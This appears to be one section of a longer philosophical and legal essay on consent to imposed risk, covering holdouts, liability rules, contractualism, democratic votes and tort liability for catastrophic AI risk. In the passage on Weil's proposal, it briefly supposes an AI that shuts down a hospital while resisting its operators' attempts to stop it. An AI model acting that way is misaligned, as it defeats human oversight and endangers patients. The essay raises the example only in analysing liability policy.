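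These demands make sense. Once 99 neighbours have signed for $7,500 each, the owners still have $257,500 to spend, and they lose the whole project without the last signature. The last neighbour can therefore ask for far more than $7,500. All the neighbours would like to sign last, so they are in no hurry.

Neighbours who refuse in this way are holdouts. They are hard to tell apart from people who sincerely don't want the risk, because a holdout's best tactic is to sound sincere.

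Buyers as well as sellers can prevent a worthwhile sale. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) imagine a tract of land called Guidacres, whose 1,000 owners each value their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park, so the land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town. If enough owners guess at the $2 million difference and ask for a share of it, the price can rise above $10 million. Even if the owners agree to sell for $8 million, some citizens may claim that the park is worth only $50 to them, or nothing, and hope that others will pay.

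### Why bargaining fails in large groups

Two results in economics imply that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can solve this problem, including sealed bids or a deadline. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a polluting firm that must compensate everyone it affects. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. In both models, the chance that people agree to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that the project is worthwhile.

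The models assume that each person can refuse, and that only that person knows what the project would cost them. Costs are independent, so knowing one neighbour's cost doesn't help predict another's. Compensation must come from the project's proceeds. People are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain or loss. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018) take this assumption from Rob. Finally, some people's costs might exceed the project's value per head. Otherwise, the owners could secure everyone's consent by paying each person the highest possible cost.

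An example shows why agreement fails. Suppose nine neighbours in ten would lose $4,000 from the project, and one in ten, who has asthma, would lose $14,000. The average is still $5,000, and the project is still worth $10,000 per neighbour. The owners know these proportions but not who has asthma.

1. A neighbour with asthma will sign only for $14,000 or more.
2. A healthy neighbour can claim to have asthma, collect $14,000 and make a profit of $10,000.
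3. The lie carries some risk, because the owners may cancel the project if too many people claim high costs. But in a large group, one more claim hardly ever makes the difference.
4. To keep healthy neighbours honest, the owners must therefore pay them nearly $14,000 as well.
5. Paying 100 neighbours $14,000 each costs $1.4 million, and the project is worth only $1 million.

The owners could make lying riskier by cancelling the project whenever more than a few people claim to have asthma, but then they would cancel many good projects. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) gives a formula for what any such scheme can achieve. With these numbers, the project is worth building in practically every case, but under the best possible scheme it would be built about 77% of the time with ten neighbours, 21% with 100, and about once in 100,000 times with 1,000.

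Giving the right to the polluter instead doesn't solve the problem. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that if the owners may pollute freely and the neighbours must pay them to stop, each neighbour pretends to mind the smoke less than they do, to pay less. In a large town they can't raise the money, even if clean air is worth more to them than the smoke is worth to the owners. So the results are a reason not to require a large group to bargain, whichever side has the right to refuse.

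Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Pesendorfer's example is a plant that emits chlorofluorocarbons. When scientists find that these gases damage the ozone layer, many people change their minds about the plant at the same time. A mediator who has heard everyone else's answer can then partly predict yours, which makes exaggeration less profitable. Pesendorfer proves that worthwhile projects can then go ahead in large groups, even if the mediator can't fine anyone. But the most profitable scheme pays people with high costs only when *everyone* claims high costs. A neighbour with asthma would have a tiny chance of an enormous sum and would almost always get nothing. Hardly anyone would call that compensation, even though it may cover the neighbour's loss on average.

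Neeman's solution divides the right, so that the owners may run the plant up to some fraction of its capacity without asking but need everyone's agreement to go further. A neighbour might then pay for less smoke or be paid for more, so overstating or understating the harm can backfire. In one example with fifteen residents, this works if the owners' guaranteed share is between 53.1% and 53.8% of capacity, but after a small change in the assumptions, no share works.

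An arbitrator can impose the efficient outcome when voluntary bargaining fails. In a simplified version of the model, the coercion required shrinks very quickly as the group grows, and it falls entirely on the firm, which still makes a profit. This is encouraging, but the neighbours give up their veto over part of the smoke.

### Taking without asking

The law can deal with holdouts more directly by not requiring their consent. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways to protect an entitlement, such as a right to land or clean air. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder, who can refuse any offer. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement by paying a price set by a third party, such as a court. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it even if they want to, just as people may not sell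 themselves into slavery. All three rules can apply to the same house. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, the government can take it for a road if it pays compensation, and the owner can't validly sell it while drunk.

Requiring consent to risk amounts to protecting people's safety with a property rule. A liability rule removes the veto, because refusing changes neither the outcome nor the price. The town could take Guidacres by eminent domain (compulsory purchase), pay each owner $8,000 and get its park, and no owner would gain by holding out.

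Calabresi and Melamed apply the same reasoning to accidents. If people had a property right not to be accidentally injured, drivers would have to negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit and "buy the right to knock off an arm or a leg". That would rule out many worthwhile activities, which is the veto problem. So the law lets people drive and makes them pay for at least some of the injuries they cause.

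New York's highest court applied a liability rule in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Company* (1970). Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging its neighbours' property. The neighbours' total permanent loss was $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. If the neighbours could have shut it down, they could have demanded millions to let it reopen. The court instead allowed the plant to keep running if it paid them for the permanent damage. One judge dissented, objecting that the court was licensing a continuing wrong.

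Calabresi and Melamed also describe a less familiar liability rule, under which the neighbours may stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter. This might be fairest if the neighbours are rich and the factory employs poor people and was there before the houses. But the neighbours would have to divide the bill among themselves, and each would have a reason to understate how much they value clean air.

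### What the money leaves out

Under a liability rule, somebody has to set the price. Suppose one owner at Guidacres says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money, or he may love the place. Calabresi and Melamed admit that the authorities usually can't tell which, so the authorities pay what the land is worth "objectively", knowing that this may be too little. The rule therefore forces a sale on owners who sincerely don't want to sell as well as on holdouts.

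In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why we should not permit every violation of people's rights as long as the victims are fully compensated, meaning they end up no worse off than if the violation had not happened. One of his answers is that the violator would get all the gains. In the example with 100 neighbours, $5,000 each is full compensation, so the owners would keep the entire $500,000 surplus. In a voluntary deal, the neighbours would usually get some of it. Nozick sees no reason why the buyer of a right should always get the best possible bargain.

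His other answer is fear. Suppose anyone may break your arm as long as they pay for it afterwards. Even if the payments are generous, people will go about afraid of assault. Those who are never attacked get nothing for their worry, and no single attacker is responsible for it. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. He uses a similar argument to let a dominant protection agency stop other people from enforcing justice for themselves. But the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thinks this prohibition requires compensation too. That resembles the rule under which the neighbours may close the factory if they pay its owners.

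Fear is a good reason to forbid breaking people's arms, but it is a less reliable guide to which risks to forbid. People may fear a harmless antenna while ignoring a gas that is killing them. If anyone's fear were enough to justify prohibiting an activity, the people who worry most would again be able to veto it.

The owners could meet part of Nozick's objection by paying for the risk rather than for injuries. If a death is valued at $10 million, every neighbour would get $10 a year, whether or not they fell ill. McCarthy holds that permissibly infringing a right can leave a debt. For example, I may take your drug to save my life, but I then owe you for it. McCarthy also thinks people should be liable for imposing risks. Handfield and Pisciotta defend this idea in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* against critics who think it conflicts with negligence law.

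In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm finds it impractical to compensate people for every infringement. Suppose making toast carries a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. At $10 million per death, anyone who makes toast would owe the neighbour one cent, and delivering it would cost more than that. A driver would owe tiny sums to hundreds of strangers after every trip. If people may act only when they can pay such debts, most ordinary activities are forbidden again. Drivers could pay into a common fund instead, but then most of the people they endanger would never receive any money.

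At the same rate, the repairman's 0.9 chance of death would cost $9 million, but few people would accept such a large risk for that sum, and no payment afterwards could make a dead man as well off as he was. His family can sue, but the damages may be low. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024) that awards for deaths tend not to include what life was worth to the person who died.

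Calabresi and Melamed would also limit the use of liability rules. They argue that a thief should not be allowed to take something and simply pay for it, because a court can only roughly estimate what it is worth to its owner, and the thief could have asked the owner to name a price. They think the case against such forced sales is even stronger for bodily injuries. A driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian, but the factory's managers are standing next to the repairman and can ask him. The plant's owners are somewhere in between, because they know roughly whom they will endanger, but holdouts could make a deal impossible.

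### When nobody is left to pay

Compensation requires that someone survives to pay it and someone survives to receive it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Tort law, which lets people sue each other for wrongs other than broken contracts, can't help if everyone is dead, if the courts have stopped working, or if the damages are far more than the company responsible can pay.

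A company can owe more in damages than it can pay long before everyone is dead. According to Weil, insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which at $10 million per death covers 1,000 deaths. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for *Noema* magazine, that a company whose AI kills a million people goes bankrupt, so the threat of further damages gives it no reason to avoid killing more.

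Weil's solution is to charge companies for the risk of catastrophes that did not happen. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the victim would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss to reflect the larger risk the company took. In Weil's example, the probability that a system kills a million people is 0.01%, and the probability that it wipes out humanity is a hundred times smaller, or one in a million. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller catastrophe and 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million per death, that comes to $81 billion.

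A court would not charge the whole amount in every case, because Weil wants to spread it over all the harms people can sue over. If a release like this typically led to ten such lawsuits, each award would be $8.1 billion, which insurance could cover. But if only one release in ten led to a lawsuit before any catastrophe, the award would have to be $810 billion, and the company would go bankrupt long before paying it all. The proposal therefore works best if dangerous systems cause many survivable harms before they cause a catastrophe.

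It also gives companies a reason to get rid of the warnings. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that a company might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes setting punitive damages higher when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A developer would pay little extra if its AI libeled someone, but a great deal if its AI shut down a hospital while resisting its operators' attempts to stop it. That is sensible, but it requires courts to understand how small failures are related to catastrophes, and experts disagree deeply about this.

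American law is another obstacle. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will allow few awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $8.1 billion would be 810 times as large. Weil worries less about juries, because he thinks their mistakes will do little harm unless they are consistently too high or too low. But without a record of past extinctions, nobody can check whether they are.

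The scheme is attractive because the government needn't know how to make AI safe. A company that expected to pay for the risks it took would have a reason to learn how, or to wait six months for better safety tools. Weil would also make developers strictly liable, however careful they had been, as the law already does for people who use explosives or keep tigers. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), because he thinks liability deals most directly with the harm companies' decisions do to others.

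### Insuring against catastrophe

By February 2026, Weil's framework also included compulsory insurance, with more cover required for systems with more dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance for ordinary AI accidents already exists. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers are introducing policies specifically for AI, but warns that insurance alone can make companies careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes.

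Larger disasters cost more than one insurer can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on part of an insurer's losses, and an arrangement under which the rest of the AI industry would pay what a bankrupt developer could not. It also considers strict liability like that for nuclear power. The paper notes that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI companies easier to insure, whereas Weil wants to expand them so that companies pay for near misses. These goals conflict because an insurer needs a predictable limit on its losses, and the risk Weil wants companies to pay for has no such limit.

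None of these arrangements can cover extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market. Its author has proposed that the government act openly as insurer of last resort and charge risk-based premiums for disasters that private insurers won't cover. A policy against extinction could never pay out, but its premium could still discourage a company from taking the risk. The premium would be a tax, which might make people safer but would not compensate anyone.

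### Does the veto come back?

A liability rule lets a company risk people's lives without their consent if it pays for the harm afterwards. If the harm would kill everyone, nobody would be left to collect compensation, so the rule gives people no protection. This is a good argument against relying on damages after the event, but it may not justify returning to a property rule, under which nobody may impose the risk without people's consent.

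The conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because one rule's failure doesn't fix the other's problems. Bargaining with eight billion people would be even more hopeless than bargaining with 1,000. Any one of them could hold out for a fortune, and the company couldn't tell that person from someone who refused because they sincerely wanted to live.

Inalienability is a third possibility. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that society might limit pollution even if people now alive are willing to sell their right to clean air, because it could leave future generations with a hazard they can't reverse. Extinction would be an extreme case, and it would also kill children too young to consent. But an inalienability rule prohibits the act instead of giving each person a veto, so even unanimous consent could not lift it.

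A liability rule could also require payment in advance. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, paying $10 to each of eight billion people would cost $80 billion, which is expensive but possible. Aaronson's 2% risk would cost $200,000 per person, or $1,600 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a decade. No company could afford that, so the price alone would stop the project, without giving any one person a veto or a reason to hold out.

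Paying people for a risk only works if somebody can estimate it. A company that puts the risk at one in a billion would owe each person one cent. The price also assumes that people would accept a 2% chance of dying for 20,000 times what they would accept for a one-in-a-million chance, and that they would want no more if everyone they love would die at the same time. Someone who would refuse any sum would still have to take the $10 and bear the risk.

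## Is it enough that people consent to the rules?

Consent to rules is agreement to a general rule or procedure that then permits particular acts some people would refuse. Someone who would refuse to live beside a plant at any price might still vote for a constitution that lets two-thirds of a town approve one. When they vote, they don't know whether the next proposal will be a chimney on their own street or a hospital that one stubborn neighbour wants to stop. If this works, everyone has actually agreed to the rule that allows the plant, and no single person can veto it.

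### How many people should have to agree?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before the group acts. This person faces two kinds of cost. One kind, external costs, is what the person expects to lose through other people's decisions, such as a tax for a distant road or soot on the laundry. External costs fall as the required share rises and reach zero at unanimity, because the person can then block anything harmful.

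Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the share of members who must agree, most steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else when one of them asks for too much, but a group that needs everybody has to satisfy every holdout. Buchanan and Tullock think decision costs might then approach infinity in a large group. They admit in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered.

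For illustration, let s be the share of people who must agree. Suppose the external cost is 100(1 − s)² and the decision cost is 60s⁴, in arbitrary units.

| Share who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 |
| 66% | 11.6 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The total is lowest where a slightly higher share would add as much in decision costs as it saves in external costs. Here that means 240s³ = 200(1 − s), so s is about 0.66, and the person would choose roughly a two-thirds rule. Different cost curves would give a different share, and Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority.

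A group can agree on a rule because nobody knows yet which decisions they will win. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that each person only has to compare what they gain from the decisions they win with what they lose from the others. If everyone faces the same uncertainty, everyone can make this comparison, and the group can unanimously adopt a rule that will sometimes override each of them.

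A rational person would choose different rules for different kinds of decisions. If a decision could severely harm someone, Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity. Their example is zoning, where a city may need near-consensus among nearby owners before it changes the permitted use of land. The plant's neighbours might reasonably ask for the same protection.

### A veto over the constitution

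Before a two-thirds rule can bind anyone, the group has to adopt it. If two-thirds of the group could adopt it, the remaining third would be bound by a rule they never agreed to. Buchanan and Tullock see that this leads to an infinite regress, in which every rule for choosing rules needs another rule, and they assume that the constitutional stage requires unanimity, which lets one person veto the constitution.

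People may be less likely to refuse a general rule than a particular plant, but that helps less as the population grows. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing the rule, and that their answers are independent. The chance that all 10,000 neighbours accept it is about 37%, compared with 0.0045% for the plant. In a country of a million people, the chance that everyone accepts the rule is practically zero.

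Holdouts can also refuse the constitution. Someone who likes the two-thirds rule could withhold agreement until the others offer a special tax exemption. A defender could reply that a group adopts a constitution only once, so even very long and difficult bargaining may be worth it. But if reaching unanimity in a large group takes a nearly unlimited amount of time and effort, doing it even once is too much.

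Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) questions whether the whole political community must authorise every legitimate action, as Buchanan and Tullock at least implicitly require. One could instead let any number of people who agree on something go ahead, as the members of a club do. This works for a chess club, but if 9,999 neighbours agree to build a plant, the smoke will also reach people who didn't agree.

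The argument also depends on people not knowing how they will fare under the rule. Buchanan and Tullock warn that it has little relevance to a society with permanent factions, one of which already dominates. Geography can also make the outcome predictable. If only one town has a river deep enough for the plant's barges, its residents know before the vote that a two-thirds rule will put the plant beside their houses, so they have the same reason to refuse the rule as to refuse the plant.

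Other people never had a chance to refuse. A plant that runs for fifty years will send smoke to people born after the town adopted its constitution. Staying in the town as adults isn't clear agreement, since some of them can't afford to leave. David Hume made this objection in 1748. He argued that a man carried onto a ship asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If the town instead asked every new adult to agree to the constitution, any of them could refuse, which helps explain why Rae considers a universal right of consent impossible.

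### Compensation in advance

If actual agreement to the rules can't be obtained, perhaps people have agreed by implication. The American legal scholar Richard Posner defended a version of this idea in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (1980). He argued that people consent to efficient legal rules because they are compensated in advance. He called rules efficient if they produce the most wealth, measured by what people are willing to pay for things.

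Posner compares the people who lose under such a rule with someone who buys a lottery ticket and doesn't win. The loser has no complaint, because the price of the ticket reflected the chance of losing. Similarly, if a factory leaves a town and land prices there fall, the landowners have already received compensation, because the risk of the factory leaving lowered the price they paid. On this reasoning, Karin paid less for her house because somebody might build a plant nearby, so nobody has to ask for her consent now.

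Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, replied that expecting to gain from a rule is different from consenting to it. The lottery player bought a ticket, but Karin may have inherited her house, or bought it when nobody expected a plant, at a price that included no discount for the risk. Even if she got a bargain, that shows only that she had a reason to accept the risk, and people often turn down offers they have good reason to accept.

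The philosopher Jules Coleman raised a further objection, described by the legal scholar Richard Craswell (1992), that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the case for a rule if the only evidence that people would have agreed is that the rule is efficient. Suppose the plant's owners show that it produces $11 million of goods a year and causes $100,000 worth of risk, then say that the neighbours would therefore have agreed to it. Their claim about consent only restates their claim about efficiency, so it doesn't answer anyone who thought the calculation insufficient because it ignores who bears the risk.

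### Refusing for good reason

Under Scanlon's contractualism, a principle is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it, even if nobody has agreed to it. Only personal reasons count, such as the burden the principle would place on the person who objects. The owners therefore can't appeal to the country's total gains. Karin still can't veto the plant just by saying no, because she has to show that the principle permitting it burdens her more heavily than the alternatives would burden anybody else.

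It matters a great deal when contractualists measure the burdens. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for measuring them beforehand, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the argument through one of Frick's cases. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there are three to choose from:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
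- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, and doctors already know who they are.

*Ex post* contractualists look at how people end up. Among a million children, Vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail for somebody, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so they choose Vaccine 1. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each child's prospects before anyone receives the vaccine. Suppose death is 0, life with one paralysed leg is 8 and full health is 10. Vaccine 1 then gives every child 8, while Vaccine 2 gives every child an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Frick chooses Vaccine 2 because anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it for that child, whichever child it was. Whatever happens,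 the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for its child given what they knew.

Vaccine 3 would kill about as many children as Vaccine 2, but Frick rejects it in favour of Vaccine 1. The 1,000 children who are certain to die cannot benefit from Vaccine 3, so their complaint is as strong before the choice as after it. Similarly, people who know in advance that a rule will ruin them can still reject it.

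Measuring burdens afterwards would bring back the veto problem in another form. The hundred plants in a country of a million people kill one person a year on average. Over a few decades somebody will almost certainly die, and that person's complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about losing some goods. The plants would have to close even if nobody had refused, and so would most roads and airports. Scanlon originally measured burdens afterwards, but he has since changed his mind and credits an earlier version of Frick's article for the change.

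Measuring them beforehand has a different problem, which Aaron James discusses in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If only people's expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. James still recommends measuring them beforehand. Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, is less hopeful. She argues that almost no real act is certain beforehand to harm anyone, and that any workable rule for ordinary risks must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Contractualists developed their theory partly to avoid such trade-offs.

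### How broad is the rule?

Karin's case shows that contractualism and cost-benefit analysis can still disagree. The hundred plants are worth $1,100 a year to each person in the country, or $11 per plant, and the local smoke costs an average neighbour $10. Suppose Karin's weak lungs double her risk, so that the smoke costs her $20, and that nobody would lose more than $11 if the plant closed.

A narrow principle would permit this plant to run in this town. Karin can reasonably reject it, because her burden of $20 is larger than the $11 that anyone else would lose if it were rejected. Contractualists don't add up the other million people's losses, which come to about $11 million. A broad principle would permit every town to have one plant. Rejecting it would cost other people $1,100 each, so Karin's $20 burden is no longer enough, even though her lungs and the smoke are the same in both cases.

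The broad principle seems the right one to assess, because every town probably has someone with weak lungs, and if each of them could reject their local plant, all one hundred would close. But a broad principle can also hide an abuse, as when the owners skip a cheap filter and remind Karin of everything she owes to industry. A contractualist can let her reject the owners' principle in favour of one that requires filters, but the result then depends on which alternatives someone thought to compare.

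Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, offers another way to distinguish these cases. The Aim Consistency Principle gives moral weight to the aims an action is in principle consistent with, whatever the agent actually intends. Running a plant with good filters is consistent with wanting nobody to fall ill. Knowingly leaving out a cheap filter is harder to reconcile with that aim. The principle would give Karin a reason to object to careless risks without letting her veto every risk.

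### Does it help not to know the victim?

If people's complaints depend on their prospects beforehand, those complaints also depend on what anyone knows. Rüger changes the vaccine case so that doctors have tested the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the third vaccine will fail, but have lost the records that identify them. On Frick's view, every child now has a 99.9% chance that the vaccine will work, so using it becomes permissible. Rüger finds this hard to believe, because the vaccine will fail for the same number of children whether or not the doctors have the records.

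In his other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and forces you to choose where he shoots. He can fire at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass that will stop the bullets but splinter and permanently disfigure the hostages. Disfigurement leaves a hostage at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the box of ordinary glass, contractualists tell you to save her, since she would lose 10 and each of the others would lose only 0.5.

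Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the villain shoots at it, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, and an expected score of about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, the expected score is about 9.52. Each hostage's expected score is higher if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box, so Frick's view favours that. Rüger can't see why someone should die because the glass has been painted.

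This matters for the plant because its owners may be able to choose how much to know. If a genetic test could show which neighbours the smoke will kill, those people could reject the plant. Without the test, every neighbour has only a tiny complaint. Frick offers a partial answer. He would excuse doctors from finding the doomed children only if the limits on the cost of looking are justifiable. By that standard, owners who skip a cheap test to protect their permit would have no excuse.

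Other contractualists have tried to repair the theory. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that a complaint should be discounted for improbability only when the risk is objective, meaning that the chance exists in the world and not just in our ignorance. Zeta's complaint would then keep its full strength in the opaque box, because her fate is already settled. But if genes already settle which neighbours the smoke will kill, their complaints keep their full strength too, and the plant may have to close even though nobody knows who they are. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. This seems to match what most people care about, but someone then has to decide how much weight to give each.

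### A rule for risks that nobody survives

Buchanan and Tullock can justify overriding people because each person expects a long series of decisions. Someone who loses the vote on the plant may win the vote on the hospital. Extinction ends the series, so nobody can make up for it by winning later. Hansson similarly observes that some extreme effects, such as a nuclear war, could not average out even across all the decisions humanity makes.

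In their theory, the best rule does become stricter as the possible damage grows. If the external cost in the earlier example is a hundred times larger, at 10,000(1 − s)², the best share rises from about 66% to nearly 99%. With the shape of curve I chose, it never quite reaches 100%, because overriding the last few people adds almost nothing to the external cost. If the external cost fell in a straight line from 240 or more to zero, unanimity would have the lowest total cost. But the model assumes that people who vote yes avoid the harm. In an extinction, the supporters die as well, so a high threshold protects people only by making them less likely to approve something lethal.

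Contractualism can give a less cautious answer. Imagine a technology that would give everyone perfect health but has a 2% chance of killing everyone, which is the risk Aaronson said he might accept. If perfect health scores 10 and death scores 0, each person's expected score with the technology is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose eight billion healthy people are now at 9.9, and one sick man, whom nothing else can help, is at 8. The technology lowers each healthy person's expected score by 0.1 and raises the sick man's by 1.8. If only the strongest individual claim counts, and claims are measured before anyone knows the outcome, his claim wins. The others must accept 160 million expected deaths because their smaller claims can't be added together. The scores leave out their children and everything else they would lose in an extinction, and including these might reverse the result. But without some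 limit on total harm, this version of contractualism replaces the individual veto with one person's power to demand a project.

A very cautious person might judge each option by its worst possible outcome, an approach called maximin. They would reject any rule that permits a risk of extinction if some alternative carries no such risk. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, because a car might kill them. A cautious person could answer that they use maximin only for disasters nobody survives, but they would still have to refuse a cure for cancer that carried a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction.

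Someone less extreme might accept a fixed limit on the total risk from all such projects, and require nearly everyone's agreement to raise it. This would keep a bare majority from gambling with everyone's lives, but it wouldn't let one eccentric block the cure. As with a plant that is already running, the default would matter too. Requiring 99% agreement to restrict a company that was already endangering everyone would protect the company, so the cautious person would want the company to need 99% agreement to continue.

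## Can a democratic vote stand in for each person's consent?

Few people get to agree to a constitution, but many can vote. Suppose the town holds a referendum on the plant, and 9,990 neighbours vote yes while ten vote no. The owners now have democratic authorization, meaning that a vote or an accountable public body has given permission on behalf of everyone affected. They can start building, even though the smoke will reach the ten who voted no.

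Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, a voter who opposes the plant may get it anyway. Voting doesn't turn that refusal into consent, since some people vote only because staying at home would make it easier for others to endanger them. C2G's *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?* points out that no political process can bind people to its decisions and also give them a right to opt out. The ten have therefore not consented, and a defender of the referendum has to justify letting the owners endanger them.

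### What voters get in place of a veto

A vote treats the neighbours more equally than a veto does. Under a unanimity rule, one person who prefers the default outweighs 9,999 who don't, whereas a referendum gives every ballot the same weight, whichever side it is for.

A large electorate may also be a good judge of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent notes that a central defence of democracy against Plato, who preferred rule by experts, rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of being right about whether the smoke is as harmless as the owners claim. If their judgments are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance instead, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. But the theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, and the question of how much risk Karin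 should bear so that other people can have cheaper goods may not have one.

Voters can also change their minds. The people who lost can campaign, replace the council at the next election, and close the plant or make its owners fit a filter. If that takes four years, each neighbour will have faced a risk of four in a million, instead of the fifty in a million that would build up over fifty years. Officials who expect to face those voters have a reason to listen to them before approving anything.

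Hansson complains that consent procedures offer people a finished proposal. An elected council can partly address this complaint, because it can move the site or change the design. A referendum addresses it less well, because voters get a question that somebody else has already written.

### When the majority has little to lose

None of this protects a minority that loses every time. In the country with a plant in each of its 100 towns, putting all the plants around one town instead would leave each person elsewhere $10 a year better off and each resident of that town $990 a year worse off. If people vote for their own interests, 99% will choose the single site, and the town will lose the next vote too, however hard it campaigns.

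Some ethnically divided countries deal with a similar problem by giving each community a veto over decisions that threaten its vital interests. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) acknowledges that such vetoes can cause deadlock, and proposes that a community should have to justify its veto in terms that are fair to everyone's interests, rather than decide for itself what is vital. The town with 100 plants could probably justify a veto this way, but a town that refused even one plant while buying what the other 99 produced probably could not. Because the veto belongs to the community, it would not help Karin if her own town voted for the plant.

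### Votes in proportion to stakes

The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to Hansson in 2009 that the veto is not a good enough reason to give up on informed consent for groups. In his view, vetoes are appropriate for some collective decisions, and in the rest, each person's power should match their stake in the decision. Ownership alone doesn't earn a veto. It would be strange, for example, if a landowner could refuse the use of land that meant nothing to them when other people needed it to survive.

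Suppose the country with 100 towns gives each person one vote for every dollar a year they would gain or lose from putting all the plants in one place.

| | People elsewhere | Residents of the chosen town |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly stake per person | $10 gain | $990 loss |
| Result with one vote each | 990,000 for | 10,000 against |
| Result with one vote per dollar | 9.9 million for | 9.9 million against |

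Weighting the votes turns a landslide against the town into a tie, which is a large improvement for the town. But if the weights are accurate and everyone votes for their own interests, a proposal passes exactly when the total gains exceed the total losses, which is the collectivist principle. The vote is tied only because the two arrangements are worth the same in total. If the single site saved everyone elsewhere one more dollar, the town would lose.

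Varelius measures stakes by the seriousness of the interests involved rather than in dollars. He adapts a scale from work on the harm crimes do, and gives different values to moving up and moving down it. If each dollar lost counted double, the town would win by 19.8 million votes to 9.9 million. He also discusses compensating people whose interests a decision infringes. Somebody would still have to set the weights, and the neighbours would have the same reason to exaggerate their losses as when they were bargaining over a price.

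The repairman case shows why Varelius still needs vetoes in some cases. If people's votes matched their chance of death, the repairman would have 0.9 votes and the 10,000 neighbours would have 10 between them. They would outvote him and send him into the machine room. Someone who finds this unacceptable will want to give him a veto because his life is at stake. Varelius leaves open whether a desperate situation, such as a war or a natural disaster, could outweigh a person's claim to their own life.

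When a technology might kill everyone, each person has one life to lose, so all the votes have roughly the same weight and the weighted vote becomes an ordinary one. If 51% of eight billion people voted in favour, they would impose the risk on the 3.9 billion who voted against. Weighting votes by remaining years of life would give a 20-year-old with sixty years left six times as many votes as an 80-year-old with ten, but the majority of votes would still decide. If a threat to one's life gave a person a veto instead, everyone on earth would have one. Matching power to stakes helps most when a few people stand to lose much more than the rest, and nobody does in an extinction.

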